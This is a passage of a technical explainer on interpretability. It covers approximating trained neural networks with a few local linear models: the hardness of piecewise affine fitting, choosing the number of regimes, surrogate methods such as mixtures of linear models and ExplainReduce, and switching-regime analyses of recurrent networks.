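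This guarantee is lost if a loan application contains even one yes-or-no question, because the hyperplanes "yes" and "no" cover every applicant and the condition fails for any $K$ above 1. The regimes may still be unique for other reasons, but an auditor would have to check. *Testing for genuine multimodality in finite mixture models* proposes simulating new data from the fitted model, refitting the model many times, and looking for separate clusters of solutions. Noel and Schiltz show what happens when the regimes are not unique, using 50 simulated samples from two groups of individuals, each measured at two times. When both groups followed straight lines, the estimated intercepts fell near the true values of 3 and 0. When the groups followed parabolas, the estimates scattered between −1.31 and 10.75 without forming two clusters, because many parabolas pass through any two points.

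### Why exact fitting is hard

Trying every assignment of $N$ points to $K$ regimes would mean $K^N$ sets of regressions. Lauer proved that finding the best piecewise affine fit is NP-hard, so a method that is efficient on every dataset probably doesn't exist. The proof turns a number puzzle into a dataset. The puzzle is to divide a list of whole numbers $s_1, \dots, s_d$ into two groups with equal sums. The dataset has $d$ inputs and contains the following points:

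- for each number, the input with $s_i$ in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and its mirror image with $-s_i$, both with output $s_i$;
- the input $(s_1, \dots, s_d)$ and its mirror image, both with output 0;
- the input with zeros everywhere, with output 0.

For the numbers 3, 5 and 8, the function $|x_1 + x_2 - x_3|$ fits all nine points exactly, since $3 + 5 - 8 = 0$. This function has two linear pieces, and the signs of its terms show how to divide the numbers into two groups with equal sums. Lauer shows that, for any list of numbers, two regimes can fit the data perfectly only if such a division exists. Fitting the regimes is therefore NP-hard even when there are only two and the data has no noise.

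*On the complexity of switching linear regression* (Lauer, 2015) gives a similar proof for labels that switch arbitrarily. It uses pairs of data points with the same input and different outputs, which a network never produces. The piecewise affine proof needs no such pairs, and two ReLU units are enough to compute the function being sought.

When the number of inputs $d$ and the number of regimes $K$ are fixed, some exact methods run in time polynomial in $N$. Lauer's bounds on the number of assignments to examine are of the order $N^{dK(K-1)/2}$ for piecewise affine regression and $N^{2dK(K-1)}$ for arbitrary switching. For a thousand points, the piecewise affine bound is about a million assignments with two inputs and two regimes, and about $10^{300}$ with ten inputs and five regimes.

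These are worst cases, and ordinary data may be far easier. *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures* (2026) notes that in clustering, worst-case hardness is a poor guide to the difficulty of typical instances. Theorists instead try to show that restricted families of algorithms fail on random data. They have often relied on a conjecture that when these families fail, all efficient algorithms fail too. The standard version of that conjecture was recently disproved, so the case for hardness on typical data is less settled than it was.

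Algorithms for recovering a mixture of regressions have improved. According to *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025), the most efficient one takes time that grows slightly faster than any polynomial in the number of regimes. A 2024 method runs in fully polynomial time for a fixed level of noise, but it estimates the distribution of the data. A good estimate of that distribution can predict how outputs scatter without identifying the separate relations that an auditor wants.

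### Choosing $K$

More regimes always fit the data at least as well, so the fit alone can't determine $K$. A common remedy is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which *Model-based clustering using a new mixture of circular regressions* (2026) uses in its standard form:

$$\text{BIC}(K) = -2\,\ell_K + p_K \log n.$$

Here $\ell_K$ is the highest log-likelihood found with $K$ regimes, and $p_K$ is the number of fitted parameters. The analyst computes BIC for each $K$ up to some maximum and picks the $K$ with the smallest BIC. A mixture with $d$ inputs and a common $\sigma$ has $K(d+2)$ parameters. With ten inputs, an extra regime adds 12 parameters, so it lowers BIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than $6 \log n$, which is about 55 for 10,000 data points and 83 for a million.

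BIC works well when the data come from $K$ linear relations with normal errors. Suppose instead that the errors are slightly skewed, and that adding a regime to fit the skew raises the log-likelihood by 0.001 per data point. With 10,000 points the total gain is 10, which is less than BIC's penalty for the extra regime. With a million points the gain is 1,000, and BIC selects the extra regime because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the number of points.

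Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) proved in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* that if the assumed shape of the components in a Bayesian mixture model is even slightly wrong, the probability assigned to any particular number of components, $K$, tends to zero as the data grow. On gene-expression data, the estimate of $K$ looked certain at every sample size but kept rising as the sample grew. If the analyst sets an upper limit on $K$, the estimate typically ends up at that limit.

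Simulations show the same effect with BIC and related tests. In *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026), EM with BIC found far more than two components in data from two skewed groups. In the regression simulations of *Estimating the Number of Components in Panel Data Finite Mixture Regression Models* (2025), a test that wrongly assumed normal errors chose four components instead of the true three more often in larger samples. According to *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025), there is no known general proof that BIC-sized penalties find the smallest adequate $K$ when the model is wrong.

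Held-out error is the other usual guide. The analyst fits the regimes on some of the data and measures the error on the rest, which exposes regimes that only fit noise. The test is fair only if a membership rule chooses the regime from the input, since otherwise even five constants that ignore the input can do well. If the true relation is a smooth curve, extra pieces improve predictions, so the held-out error keeps falling until there is too little data to fit more pieces. Lauer calls the problem ill-posed when $K$ is free, because the solution is then only a trade-off between the number of regimes and accuracy.

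### A kink and a curve

The function $|x|$ on the interval from −1 to 1 is a simple case where $K$ has a definite value. The best single line is the constant ½, with a maximum error of ½, and two lines fit exactly. So $K = 2$ at any tolerance below ½.

For $x^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1, the best line over a piece of width $h$ has an error of $h^2/8$, as in the parabola network. The error depends only on the width, so equal pieces are best, and $K$ of them have an error of

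$$\frac{1}{8K^2}.$$

A tolerance of 0.001 therefore needs 12 pieces, and one of 0.00001 needs 112. The table also includes a function that combines a kink with slight curvature.

| $K$ | $\lvert x\rvert$ on [−1, 1] | $x^2$ on [0, 1] | $\lvert x\rvert + 0.1x^2$ on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.0125 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.0078 | 0.0031 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.0020 | 0.00078 |
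| 16 | 0 | 0.00049 | 0.00020 |

In the last column, adding a second line reduces the error 44-fold, while each later doubling of $K$ reduces it only 4-fold. A plot of error against $K$ therefore bends sharply at 2. An auditor can reasonably report two regimes with a tolerance of 0.0125, and add that each is slightly curved. The column for $x^2$ has no such bend, so the choice of $K$ there only sets the resolution of the approximation.

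BIC does not make this distinction. Suppose an analyst fits $K$ equal segments to $x^2$ by least squares, with $\sigma$ fixed at 0.01 and three parameters per segment (slope, constant and border). BIC is lowest at 6 segments with a thousand evenly spaced points and at 22 with a million, although the function is the same. For $|x|$, BIC is lowest at two segments in both cases, provided the border may fall at zero.

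For smooth functions of one input in general, the number of pieces needed at a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ is about

$$\frac{1}{4\sqrt{\varepsilon}} \int \sqrt{|f''(x)|}\, dx.$$

Straight stretches, where $f''$ is zero, add almost nothing to the number of line segments needed to approximate a function. This number matters to circuit designers because fast hardware computes some functions from stored line segments, as Frenzen, Sasao and Butler explain in *On the number of segments needed in a piecewise linear approximation* (2010).

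The count grows much faster with several inputs. Liu, Hu and Peng (2026), in *SOC-ICNN*, prove a lower bound for functions that curve upwards everywhere at least as sharply as $\frac{\mu}{2}\|x\|^2$. Take two points a distance $r$ apart within one convex piece. At the midpoint, the function lies at least $\mu r^2/8$ below the average of its values at the two points. A linear function cannot follow this dip, and an error of $\varepsilon$ in each direction absorbs at most $2\varepsilon$ of it, so $r$ is at most $4\sqrt{\varepsilon/\mu}$. Pieces this small can cover a region of volume $V$ in $d$ dimensions only if their number is at least

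$$\frac{V}{\omega_d\, 2^d} \left(\frac{\mu}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d/2},$$

where $\omega_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. For $x^2$ on the unit interval, this gives exactly $1/\sqrt{8\varepsilon}$, the count above. For the average of ten squared inputs, each between 0 and 1, it gives at least 1,226 pieces at a tolerance of 0.01 and about 123 million at 0.001.

The bound depends on the pieces being convex. The average of ten squares lies between 0 and 1, so 50 constants match it to within 0.01 if each is used wherever the function is that close to it. These 50 regimes are curved shells. As with the five constants, finding which regime an input belongs to requires computing the function, so an error curve is informative only if the membership rules stay simple as $K$ grows.

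An auditor who also needs correct slopes needs even more pieces. On a piece of width $1/K$, the slope of $x^2$ differs from that of the line by up to $1/K$, so slopes accurate to 0.001 take 1,000 pieces instead of 12. Park and Kim (2026), in *Structure-Preserving Neural Approximation of Convex, Semiconvex, and Quasiconvex Functions*, prove that for smooth convex functions in general, an error that includes the slopes falls only like $K^{-1/d}$, so the number of pieces grows like $\varepsilon^{-d}$ instead of $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$. A decomposition that predicts loan scores well may therefore be too coarse to check how the scores respond to income.

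Curved local models don't necessarily reduce the number of pieces needed. *Certification of Real Inequalities* (2014) builds functions as the maximum of several quadratics of fixed curvature. Two of them reproduce $|x| - x^2/2$ exactly, but a general smooth function of $d$ inputs still needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$ quadratics to reach error $\varepsilon$.

### When the data come from a network

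An auditor with access to a network's weights has three advantages over an economist. The outputs contain no noise, and the auditor can query any input and compute the network's slopes there.

Knowing the slopes makes most of EM unnecessary, because the output and the Jacobian at one input give the exact linear function there. In the example with four points, the slopes are −1, −1, 1 and 1, so the two groups are obvious without any iteration. Lauer's hard dataset becomes easy too, because a network that computes $|x_1 + x_2 - x_3|$ has slopes of $(1, 1, -1)$ or their opposites at almost every input. *Efficient reductions from a Gaussian source with applications to statistical-computational tradeoffs* (2025) discusses mixtures of two opposite regressions in which only $k$ inputs matter. Under a standard conjecture, every efficient algorithm for this problem needs data that grows like $k^2$,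 because the random label hides the sign of the relation, which a Jacobian would show directly.

Querying a network at extra inputs can resolve ambiguous data, as the observation at $x = 2$ did for the flat and crossing lines. But those inputs may be unrealistic. A network will return a score for an applicant whose answer to a yes-or-no question is 0.5, and its behaviour there may be irrelevant to real applicants.

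Without noise, $\sigma$ becomes a tolerance that the auditor has to choose. If EM estimates it instead, the likelihood becomes infinite once the lines pass through every point. With one input, $n/2$ segments can always do this by joining neighbouring points in pairs, and no BIC penalty can outweigh an infinite likelihood. With $\sigma$ fixed, the $K$ that BIC chooses depends on the number of queries, as the 6 and 22 segments for $x^2$ show. Since the auditor decides how many queries to make, this $K$ is not a property of the network.

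A network's outputs contain no noise, which makes the error curve easier to interpret. In ordinary data, the error stops falling when it reaches the noise level, and this can look like a bend. Without noise, a bend has to come from the function itself, the choice of inputs or a failure of the fitting method.

Exact slopes can also be misleading. Adding 0.01 times the ten-layer sawtooth to a straight line changes the outputs by at most 0.01, but makes the slope jump between 10.24 above and 10.24 below the line's slope. Grouping inputs by slope would produce two regimes, neither of which resembles the overall behaviour. The auditor should therefore use slopes at single points only to propose regimes, and judge each regime by the outputs it predicts over a range of inputs.

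An auditor needs as much data as anyone else to fit a function that curves in many dimensions, and random queries will still miss a rare regime such as the bump that Stargalla and colleagues hid in a cube. Knowing the network's slopes also doesn't give the auditor a short rule for which inputs belong to which regime. But the auditor can fit local models whose membership rules use only the inputs, plot the error against $K$, and repeat the plot with more queries. If the network has a few real regimes, the bend in the plot should stay at the same $K$.

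## Experiments that replace a network by a few simple models

Several research groups have fitted small collections of simple models to trained networks and tested the collections on new data. This is a harder test than clustering a network's linear functions, because the right model for each new input has to be chosen without running the network.

### From hidden layers to a mixture of linear models

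Seo, Lin and Li (2021), in *Mixture of Linear Models Co-supervised by Deep Neural Networks*, take a trained network and, at each hidden layer, cluster the outputs for the training points. In a network with three hidden layers and six clusters per layer, every point gets three labels, such as (2, 5, 1), and points with the same three labels form a cell. A network for Californian house prices could have had 216 cells, but only 64 contained data. A cell resembles a coarse activation region because its points produce similar outputs at every layer, though their activation patterns may differ.

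The method next fits a linear model in each cell. Many cells contain too few points for this, so Seo and colleagues create 100 artificial points by adding a little random noise to the cell's average, and run the network on each one. They fit the linear model to the true outcomes at the real points and the network's outputs at the artificial ones.

The next step merges cells whose models make similar predictions. Let $V_s$ be the real and artificial points in cell $s$, and $m_s$ its linear model. In regression problems, the distance between two cells is the average squared difference between their models' predictions over the points of both cells:

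$$d_{s,t} = \frac{1}{|V_s| + |V_t|} \sum_{v \,\in\, V_s \cup V_t} \big(m_s(v) - m_t(v)\big)^2.$$

An algorithm joins similar cells step by step until it reaches the number of groups the user has set, then fits one linear model to each group. The distance it uses to compare cells takes the constants into account, unlike the merging rule based on slopes. It also gives little weight to a coefficient on a variable that hardly varies, unlike k-means on Jacobians.

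To place a new input in a group, one could run the network and look up the input's cell. Seo and colleagues reject this because the membership rule would then be as opaque as the network. They instead describe each cell by a normal distribution over the original variables and calculate the probability $\gamma_j(x)$ that input $x$ belongs to group $j$. The final prediction is a weighted average of all the groups' models,

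$$\hat m(x) = \sum_j \gamma_j(x)\, m_j(x).$$

The averaging smooths the transitions between groups but makes the coefficients harder to interpret. Suppose one group's model always predicts 100 bicycle rentals an hour, another's always predicts 200, and warm weather makes the second group more likely. The averaged prediction then rises with temperature, although temperature has a coefficient of zero in both models.

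### Accuracy on five data sets

Seo and colleagues tested the method on five data sets. The table gives root-mean-square errors for its first two data sets, where lower is better, and AUC values for the medical data. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All results are for test data, and "plain regression" means a single model of the standard type for the problem.

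| Data | Variables | Cells | Groups | Network | Mixture | Plain regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals per hour | 12 | 1,712 | 150 | 47.6 | 66.7 | 140.3 |
| Californian house prices | 8 | 64 | 30 | 0.517 | 0.584 | 0.727 |
| Parkinson's disease, from voice recordings | 753 | 52 | 3 | 0.833 | 0.851 | 0.789 |
| Survival with kidney cancer | 24 | 12 | 10 | 0.907 | 0.891 | 0.888 |
| Survival with skin cancer | 30 | 77 | 10 | 0.777 | 0.742 | 0.702 |

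The mixture closes 79% of the gap between plain regression and the network on the bike data, and 68% on the house price data. On the kidney cancer data, ten models do barely better than one. The mixture does better than the network on the Parkinson's data, but the difference of 0.018 means little with only about 150 test recordings.

The bike mixture is not simple, however. Each hour has 16 input variables after encoding, so the 150 linear models have up to 2,550 coefficients and constants, while the network, with three layers of 30 units, has 2,401 weights and biases. Assigning an hour to a group also requires the centres of all 1,712 cells, another 27,392 numbers. Seo and colleagues report that many data points fall in small groups, where the mixture works much like copying the answer from the most similar past case. They also found that the error kept falling as they allowed more groups.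 The house-price mixture is a much better summary, because its linear models have 270 coefficients and constants, compared with the network's 2,161 parameters.

The Parkinson's mixture has only three groups, but their models differ greatly in complexity. The largest group contains 442 of the 604 training recordings, and its linear model has 700 non-zero coefficients. The second model has 14, and the third has none because it classifies all 29 recordings in its group as healthy. An auditor could read the two small models, but the model that covers most of the recordings is too large for anyone to understand.

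### Describing the groups

Seo and colleagues use two methods to describe who belongs to each group. The first adds variables one at a time until they separate the group well enough from the others, as measured by the F1 score. This score combines the share of the group's members that the variables identify with the share of identified points that are members. The second method grows a decision tree and finds branches dominated by a single group. Each of these branches gives a rule made of thresholds, such as "age below 29 and diagnosed after 1996".

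The largest Parkinson's group contains 73% of the recordings, so assigning every recording to it gives an F1 score of 0.845. A single variable reached 0.87, only slightly higher, and 694 of the 753 variables exceeded 0.8 on their own. The smaller groups needed 7 and 13 variables to pass 0.8. The decision trees found rules of two to four conditions, which captured 381 of the 442 recordings in the largest group, 75 of 133 in the second and 9 of 29 in the third. The variables in these rules are statistics from speech-processing algorithms, so a doctor could apply a rule without knowing what it means.

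Seo and colleagues found no concise rules for house prices. Their example rule for the largest group has seven conditions, several of which exclude a narrow interval, such as an average occupancy between 1,239.6 and 1,241.8. The group can still be described roughly, because three variables (median income, house age and longitude) separate it from the rest with an F1 score of 0.84. It consists mostly of districts with older houses and below-median incomes in the central east of the state.

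The local models for house prices are still informative. Greater age slightly raises the value of houses in the largest group and lowers it in the second largest, which mostly covers newer houses further north. Age adds value near the coast and reduces it inland, whereas a single regression would give age one coefficient for the whole state. The seven largest groups cover about 70% of the training data, so an auditor could learn a good deal from their seven short models, even without an exact rule for where each applies.

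Reading a rule can also expose a problem with the data. For the largest group of skin-cancer patients, the trees produced three rules, each with seven or eight conditions. Together, the rules cover 26 of the group's 59 patients. Some conditions concern record-keeping, such as which edition of a staging manual the hospital used. All three rules also include a limit on how many months the patient survived, which nobody would know when predicting survival.

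### Choosing five models out of hundreds

ExplainReduce, a method by Seppäläinen and colleagues, treats the network as a black box. It starts from a large set of local explanations, each a simple model fitted near one input. LIME, a widely used technique, produces such a model by querying the network on many slightly altered copies of the input and fitting a linear model to the results. Seppäläinen and colleagues noticed that neighbouring explanations are often interchangeable, which suggested that a few, which they call the proxy set, could replace all of them.

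One version of the method looks for the $k$ explanations with the highest coverage at a given tolerance. Testing every possible selection would take too long, as there are about 255 billion ways to choose five explanations out of 500. A greedy algorithm instead starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the explanation that covers the most inputs not yet covered. If $S^*$ is the best possible set of $k$ explanations and $C$ is the coverage, the greedy set $S$ satisfies

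$$C(S) \;\ge\; \left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^k\right) C(S^*) \;\ge\; \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right) C(S^*),$$

where $1 - 1/e$ is about 0.632.

At any step of the greedy search, adding all $k$ explanations in $S^*$ would close the gap between the current coverage and $C(S^*)$. One of them must therefore close at least $1/k$ of the gap, and the greedy choice closes at least as much. So each step leaves at most $1 - 1/k$ of the gap, and $k$ steps leave at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of the original gap. For five explanations, the greedy set reaches at least 67% of the best possible coverage. In a test on four data sets small enough to search exhaustively, with 100 explanations each, it reached 97% to 99%.

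This guarantee compares the greedy set only with the best set of the same size. If the best five explanations cover 40% of the inputs, the greedy five are guaranteed to cover only 27%. In the exhaustive tests, five explanations covered between 78% and 86% of the training inputs on average, leaving 14% to 22% without an adequate description.

Seppäläinen and colleagues tested ExplainReduce on twelve data sets with between 7 and 57 columns. On most of them, about five proxies predicted the black box's output on new inputs at least as well as the full set of 500 explanations, and adding more proxies helped little. But matching the full set is a weak requirement if the full set predicts poorly. Only four of the twelve black boxes were neural networks, and most of the others were built from decision trees, so the results are weaker evidence about networks than twelve data sets would imply.

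A handful of simple models did not imitate two of the networks well. One network predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. On new inputs, a single linear model imitated it better than the full set of local explanations, but was within the tolerance for only about 60% of the data. The other network predicts a property of small molecules. With five greedily chosen proxies, the average squared error was 0.53 on the training molecules and 1.19 on new ones. An exhaustive search for the best five lowered the training error to 0.48, but the error on new molecules barely changed, at 1.18.

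### Assigning new inputs

These two results are probably due in part to the way ExplainReduce matches inputs to proxies. A training input gets the proxy with the lowest error, whereas a new input gets the proxy of the most similar training input. Only the training error therefore benefits from seeing the black box's answer first. (Some of the increase for molecules may also come from ordinary overfitting.)

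This benefit can be large. Suppose there are five local models, and each is within the tolerance on a random 30% of inputs, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them is within the tolerance is $1 - 0.7^5$, so the coverage is about 83%. But someone who has to choose a model without seeing the network's answer will be within the tolerance only 30% of the time. Coverage of about 80% is therefore possible even when the local models are nearly useless for prediction.

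Matching by similarity works well when each regime occupies its own part of the input space. Seppäläinen and colleagues generated data from four clusters, each with a different linear relation. Four proxies recovered these relations, and most new points were matched to the right proxy. In data without such clusters, neighbouring inputs may need different proxies. ExplainReduce doesn't use the location of inputs when choosing the proxies that describe them, which Seppäläinen and colleagues call its main limitation. Even when the matching succeeds, an auditor can't tell from the rule "use the model of the most similar past applicant" which kinds of applicant each model covers.

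Other methods fix the form of the membership rule in advance. *GLEAMS* (2024) queries a black-box model at points spread across the input space and repeatedly splits the space, one variable at a time, so each region is a box with its own linear model. A short series of threshold tests then assigns any new input to its box without querying the black-box model again. *Optimal Piecewise Local-Linear Approximations* (2018) also divides the input space into regions with one linear model each. Boxes fit some borders badly. The XOR network's regions, for example, have diagonal borders, which take many small boxes to follow closely.

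*Mixtures of Transparent Local Models* (Diaby, Duchesne and Marchand, 2026) defines each region as a ball instead. Each local model applies within a certain distance of a "point of interest", and one further model covers everything outside the balls. The user can choose the points, for instance an insurer's typical clients, or let the algorithm find them. "Clients similar to this one" is an easy rule to state, but with many variables it may be hard to see what makes the clients similar. Where balls overlap, training penalises contradictory predictions. If two models still disagree about a new input, the method reports the ambiguity and leaves the decision to the user.

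Choosing the form of the rule in advance can produce regimes that the network doesn't have. Cheng and colleagues object to methods that learn to route inputs to local models, because the regimes then depend on the routing objective instead of the network's internal structure. But an auditor who tests a supplier's network from outside may not mind this, as long as the local models closely predict the network's outputs.

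### Agreement with the network and accuracy on the task

An auditor needs local models that reproduce the network's mistakes, but a bank that wants to replace the network with local models needs them to predict what actually happens. These aims can conflict. Seo and colleagues trained their mixture partly on true outcomes, and their main results compare its predictions with those outcomes. The errors of 47.6 and 66.7 on the bike data imply only that the network and the mixture typically differ by between 19 and 114 rentals an hour. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) instead measures a surrogate's accuracy against the black box, and proposes varying the size of the region the surrogate has to cover.

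Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, examined the difference between the two aims with the simplest possible surrogate, a single linear model $g$ fitted to the outputs of a network $f$. The "linearity score" is the share of the variance in the network's outputs that this model reproduces:

$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(f(x))}.$$

A network that predicted medical insurance costs had a linearity score of 0.92, meaning that a linear surrogate imitated it fairly well. The network explained 87% of the variance in the true costs, but the surrogate explained only 67%, less than the 78% explained by a linear regression trained directly on those costs.

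A linear surrogate predictably does worse than ordinary regression, which finds the linear model that best fits the true costs, but the size of the difference is harder to explain. If Eshbaugh had fitted and scored both linear models by least squares on the same data, adding the difference between them to the network's output would have raised the network's share of explained variance to 98%. So the insurance figures probably also reflect how the surrogate was fitted or which data were used to score it. Even with a score of 0.92, the surrogate's typical error is 28% of the standard deviation of the network's outputs.

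Eshbaugh's experiment with Californian house prices is more useful to an auditor. Eshbaugh trained the network only on districts in the middle 80% of incomes. On new districts from that range, the linearity score was about 0.65, and the network predicted prices much better than the surrogate. In the richest tenth of districts, the score was again about 0.65, but the network's error rose from 0.519 to 0.927, and the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did. An auditor who checked only the surrogate against true prices would have underestimated the network's error there. In the poorest tenth, the score fell to 0.289, so the surrogate, a mediocre description of the network elsewhere, hardly described it there.

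A low linearity score rules out a single linear regime, but a few linear regimes could still describe the network. Eshbaugh also trained a network to reproduce $x \sin x$ for inputs between −4 and 4, and the network's linearity score was about zero. Yet by the formula for smooth curves in the preceding section, roughly eight line segments would approximate this function to within 0.1.

### Where a few models are enough

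Most successes with a few models come from tabular data, where each case is a row with a modest number of variables. But on many of these data sets, a single linear model does nearly as well as the opaque one, which leaves little for additional regimes to explain. Diaby and colleagues trained their mixtures directly on eight regression data sets and compared them with Gaussian-kernel support vector regression, a flexible but opaque method. On five of the eight, the opaque method's share of explained variance was at most 0.02 higher than a single linear model's. The table shows the other three.

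| Data | One linear model | Best result with one to four balls | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock prices | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Laser output | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Concrete strength | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

Local models closed over half of the gap for stock prices, about a quarter for the laser and none for concrete. For stock prices, two and four balls both gave 0.75, but three gave only 0.52, worse than with no balls. As with EM, the training can get stuck on poor solutions, so Diaby and colleagues restart it many times to reduce the risk.

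Seo and colleagues' results fit this pattern. For kidney cancer, their ten models came close to the network's accuracy, but so did a single model. The network's advantage over plain regression was greatest for bike rentals, where the mixture used 150 groups and still made larger errors than the network. Good local models were also easier to find than readable rules for when to use each one. The mixtures for bike rentals and house prices both predicted far better than plain regression, but the bike mixture relies on many tiny groups, and the house-price groups have no concise rules.

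Images are harder still. In an early attempt, *Explaining Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2018) fitted a Bayesian mixture of linear regressions to the outputs of networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The method infers the number of regressions from the data, up to a limit, and encourages each to rely on few pixels. As a check, Guo and colleagues blanked out the 50 to 150 pixels that the mixture rated most important for a class. The networks then recognised far fewer images of that class, while blanking out the same number of random pixels had little effect. They also made images by filling in the 50 most important pixels for a class and giving the rest random values. The networks assigned about half of these images to the intended class, although many looked like noise.

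This helps an auditor find inputs on which the networks fail. The test shows that the mixture found influential pixels, but it does not show that a few linear models reproduce the networks' outputs. Guo and colleagues also fitted a separate mixture to the images of each class, so choosing the right mixture for a new image requires already knowing its class. A global mixture for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, would have needed too much data and computation, so they instead explained an ImageNet network's decisions one photograph at a time, using a new set of altered copies of each.

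## Regimes in networks that evolve over time

The networks discussed so far take one input and return one output. A recurrent network works through a sequence, such as a heart signal, and keeps a list of numbers called the state, which it updates at every step. An auditor can then ask both which regimes the network uses and in what order.

### One rule, applied at every step

A recurrent network computes its new state $h_t$ from the previous state and the current input $u_t$:

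$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, u_t).$$

The function $F$ is the same at every step. If $F$ is linear and there is no input, the state typically settles at a fixed point (a state that $F$ leaves unchanged), oscillates, or grows without limit. A linear network can't reliably remember a yes-or-no answer, because that requires two separate stable states.

Two ReLU units are enough to fix this. Let the state be a single number and let

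$$F(h) = -1 + \max(0, 2h + 1) - \max(0, 2h - 1),$$

which doubles the state but keeps it between −1 and 1. From 0.1, the state moves to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 1, where it stays. From −0.1, it ends at −1. The rule has three linear regions, with borders at −½ and ½, and each contains one fixed point: −1, 0 or 1.

A switching linear dynamical system replaces $F$ with $K$ linear rules and a hidden label $z_t$ that selects one of them at each step:

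$$h_t = A_{z_t} h_{t-1} + V_{z_t} u_t + b_{z_t} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad P(z_{t+1} = j \mid z_t = i) = T_{ij}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise and $T$ contains the probabilities of moving from one regime to another. This is a switching regression in which each state predicts the next, and EM can fit it. The label depends only on the previous label in this basic form. In "recurrent" versions, the label also depends on the state, as it does in a ReLU network, so the model includes a membership rule.

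### Switching between fixed points

In 2013, Sussillo and Barak proposed studying a trained recurrent network by finding its fixed points and approximating the network near each one with a linear rule, given by the Jacobian there. The method doesn't specify which fixed point's rule to use for a given state, and its errors accumulate over time.

In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) addressed both problems by training the network together with a switching system. A second network estimates a fixed point near the current state, and the switching system then takes one linear step around that point. Training penalises task errors in either the original network or the switching system, differences between their states, and estimated points that are not fixed.

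A network trained to remember the last signal on each of three channels learned eight fixed points, one for each combination of stored values. Another, trained to add up one of two noisy streams depending on a cue, learned a line of fixed points for each cue, and the position along the line recorded the running total. Smith and colleagues also modelled recordings of 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements. A single linear system was enough to model every moment of every trial.

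On the two artificial tasks, the switching system followed its network more closely than the older method followed an ordinary network. The older method had the advantage of receiving its network's true state before every step, while the switching system ran through whole trials unaided.

However, joint training can change the network it is meant to explain. On the memory task, an ordinary network had different fixed points, and further training with the switching system moved them to the new arrangement. The eight regimes therefore describe a network that training had pushed towards such a description. On the other two problems, joint training made little difference to the fixed points. The membership rule is itself a neural network, which an auditor would also have to explain.

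The memory task is also a small example of Olah's objection. Each extra channel doubles the number of fixed points, but the rule that each channel keeps its last signal describes them all.

### Networks with as few ReLU units as possible

Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, limited the number of regions by design. Their network updates its state by

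$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + W \Phi(h_{t-1}) + c,$$

where $\Phi$ applies a ReLU to only $P$ of the $M$ numbers in the state and leaves the others unchanged. There are at most $2^P$ linear regions, whereas the standard version has $2^M$, as *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) sets out. With 20 numbers and two ReLUs, the limit falls from 1,048,576 to four. The membership rule is short too, since it only asks which of the $P$ numbers are positive.

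Brenner and colleagues trained these networks to imitate recorded sequences and then let them run on their own. The table shows how many regions were enough to reproduce the overall pattern.

| Data | ReLU units | Regions used |
|---|---|---|
| Rössler system | 1 | 2 |
| Lorenz-63 system | 2 | 3 |
| Human heart signal (ECG) | 2 | 3 |
| Human brain scans (fMRI), one subject | 3 | 8 |

The Rössler and Lorenz-63 systems are standard examples of chaos, each with three variables. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting point soon lead to very different paths, so even an excellent model can't predict the exact state for long. Brenner and colleagues instead compared the shape of the long-run path and its frequencies. Fidelity here therefore means only that the network produces the right kind of motion, not necessarily the right state at a given time.

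For Lorenz-63, two of the regions contain outward spirals, and the third lies between them and sends the path to one side or the other. Mathematicians had earlier constructed the same minimal descriptions of both systems by hand. The regions were almost the same across 20 training runs, while those of a standard piecewise linear network varied strongly.

Giving each region a letter turns a path into a sequence of letters, or code. Brenner and colleagues prove that the state settles at a fixed point exactly when the code ends in one letter repeated forever, and settles into a cycle exactly when the code ends in a repeating block as long as the cycle. If the code never becomes periodic, the path doesn't either. The proofs assume that the state stays bounded and that no region's matrix has an eigenvalue of size 1. They concern infinite sequences, so an auditor with a finite record could mistake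 a very long cycle for chaos. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) notes that the code also shows how much time the network spends in each regime and how often it switches.

In the heart signal, the three regions corresponded to rising activity, falling activity and the Q wave, a small dip just before the main spike of each beat. The brain-scan results are harder to interpret. In a four-region version, the regions matched the stages of the subjects' tasks with an average accuracy of 78%. But Brenner and colleagues reset part of the network's state to the recorded data every seven steps, and they had trained the ReLU units to help predict the task stage. This training encouraged the units to separate the stages, although it didn't require the stages to line up with the borders between regions.

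The smallest networks reproduced the overall structure of the chaotic systems but not their exact shape. A network with ten ReLU units reproduced the Rössler path almost perfectly. One network of this size used 45 of its 1,024 possible regions, and four of those 45 covered 80% of the data. Most of the others covered the part of the path where the system is least linear.

### The minimum and what training finds

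Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, prove a lower limit on the number of regions. Within a region, the rule is $h \mapsto Bh + c$ for some matrix $B$, so a fixed point has to satisfy $(I - B)h = c$. If $I - B$ is invertible, this equation has exactly one solution, so a network that reproduces $Q$ isolated fixed points inside its regions needs at least $Q$ regions. Lorenz-63 has three fixed points, so a network that reproduces them all needs at least three regions. The limit doesn't apply to the lines of fixed points in the adding task, where $I - B$ is not invertible.

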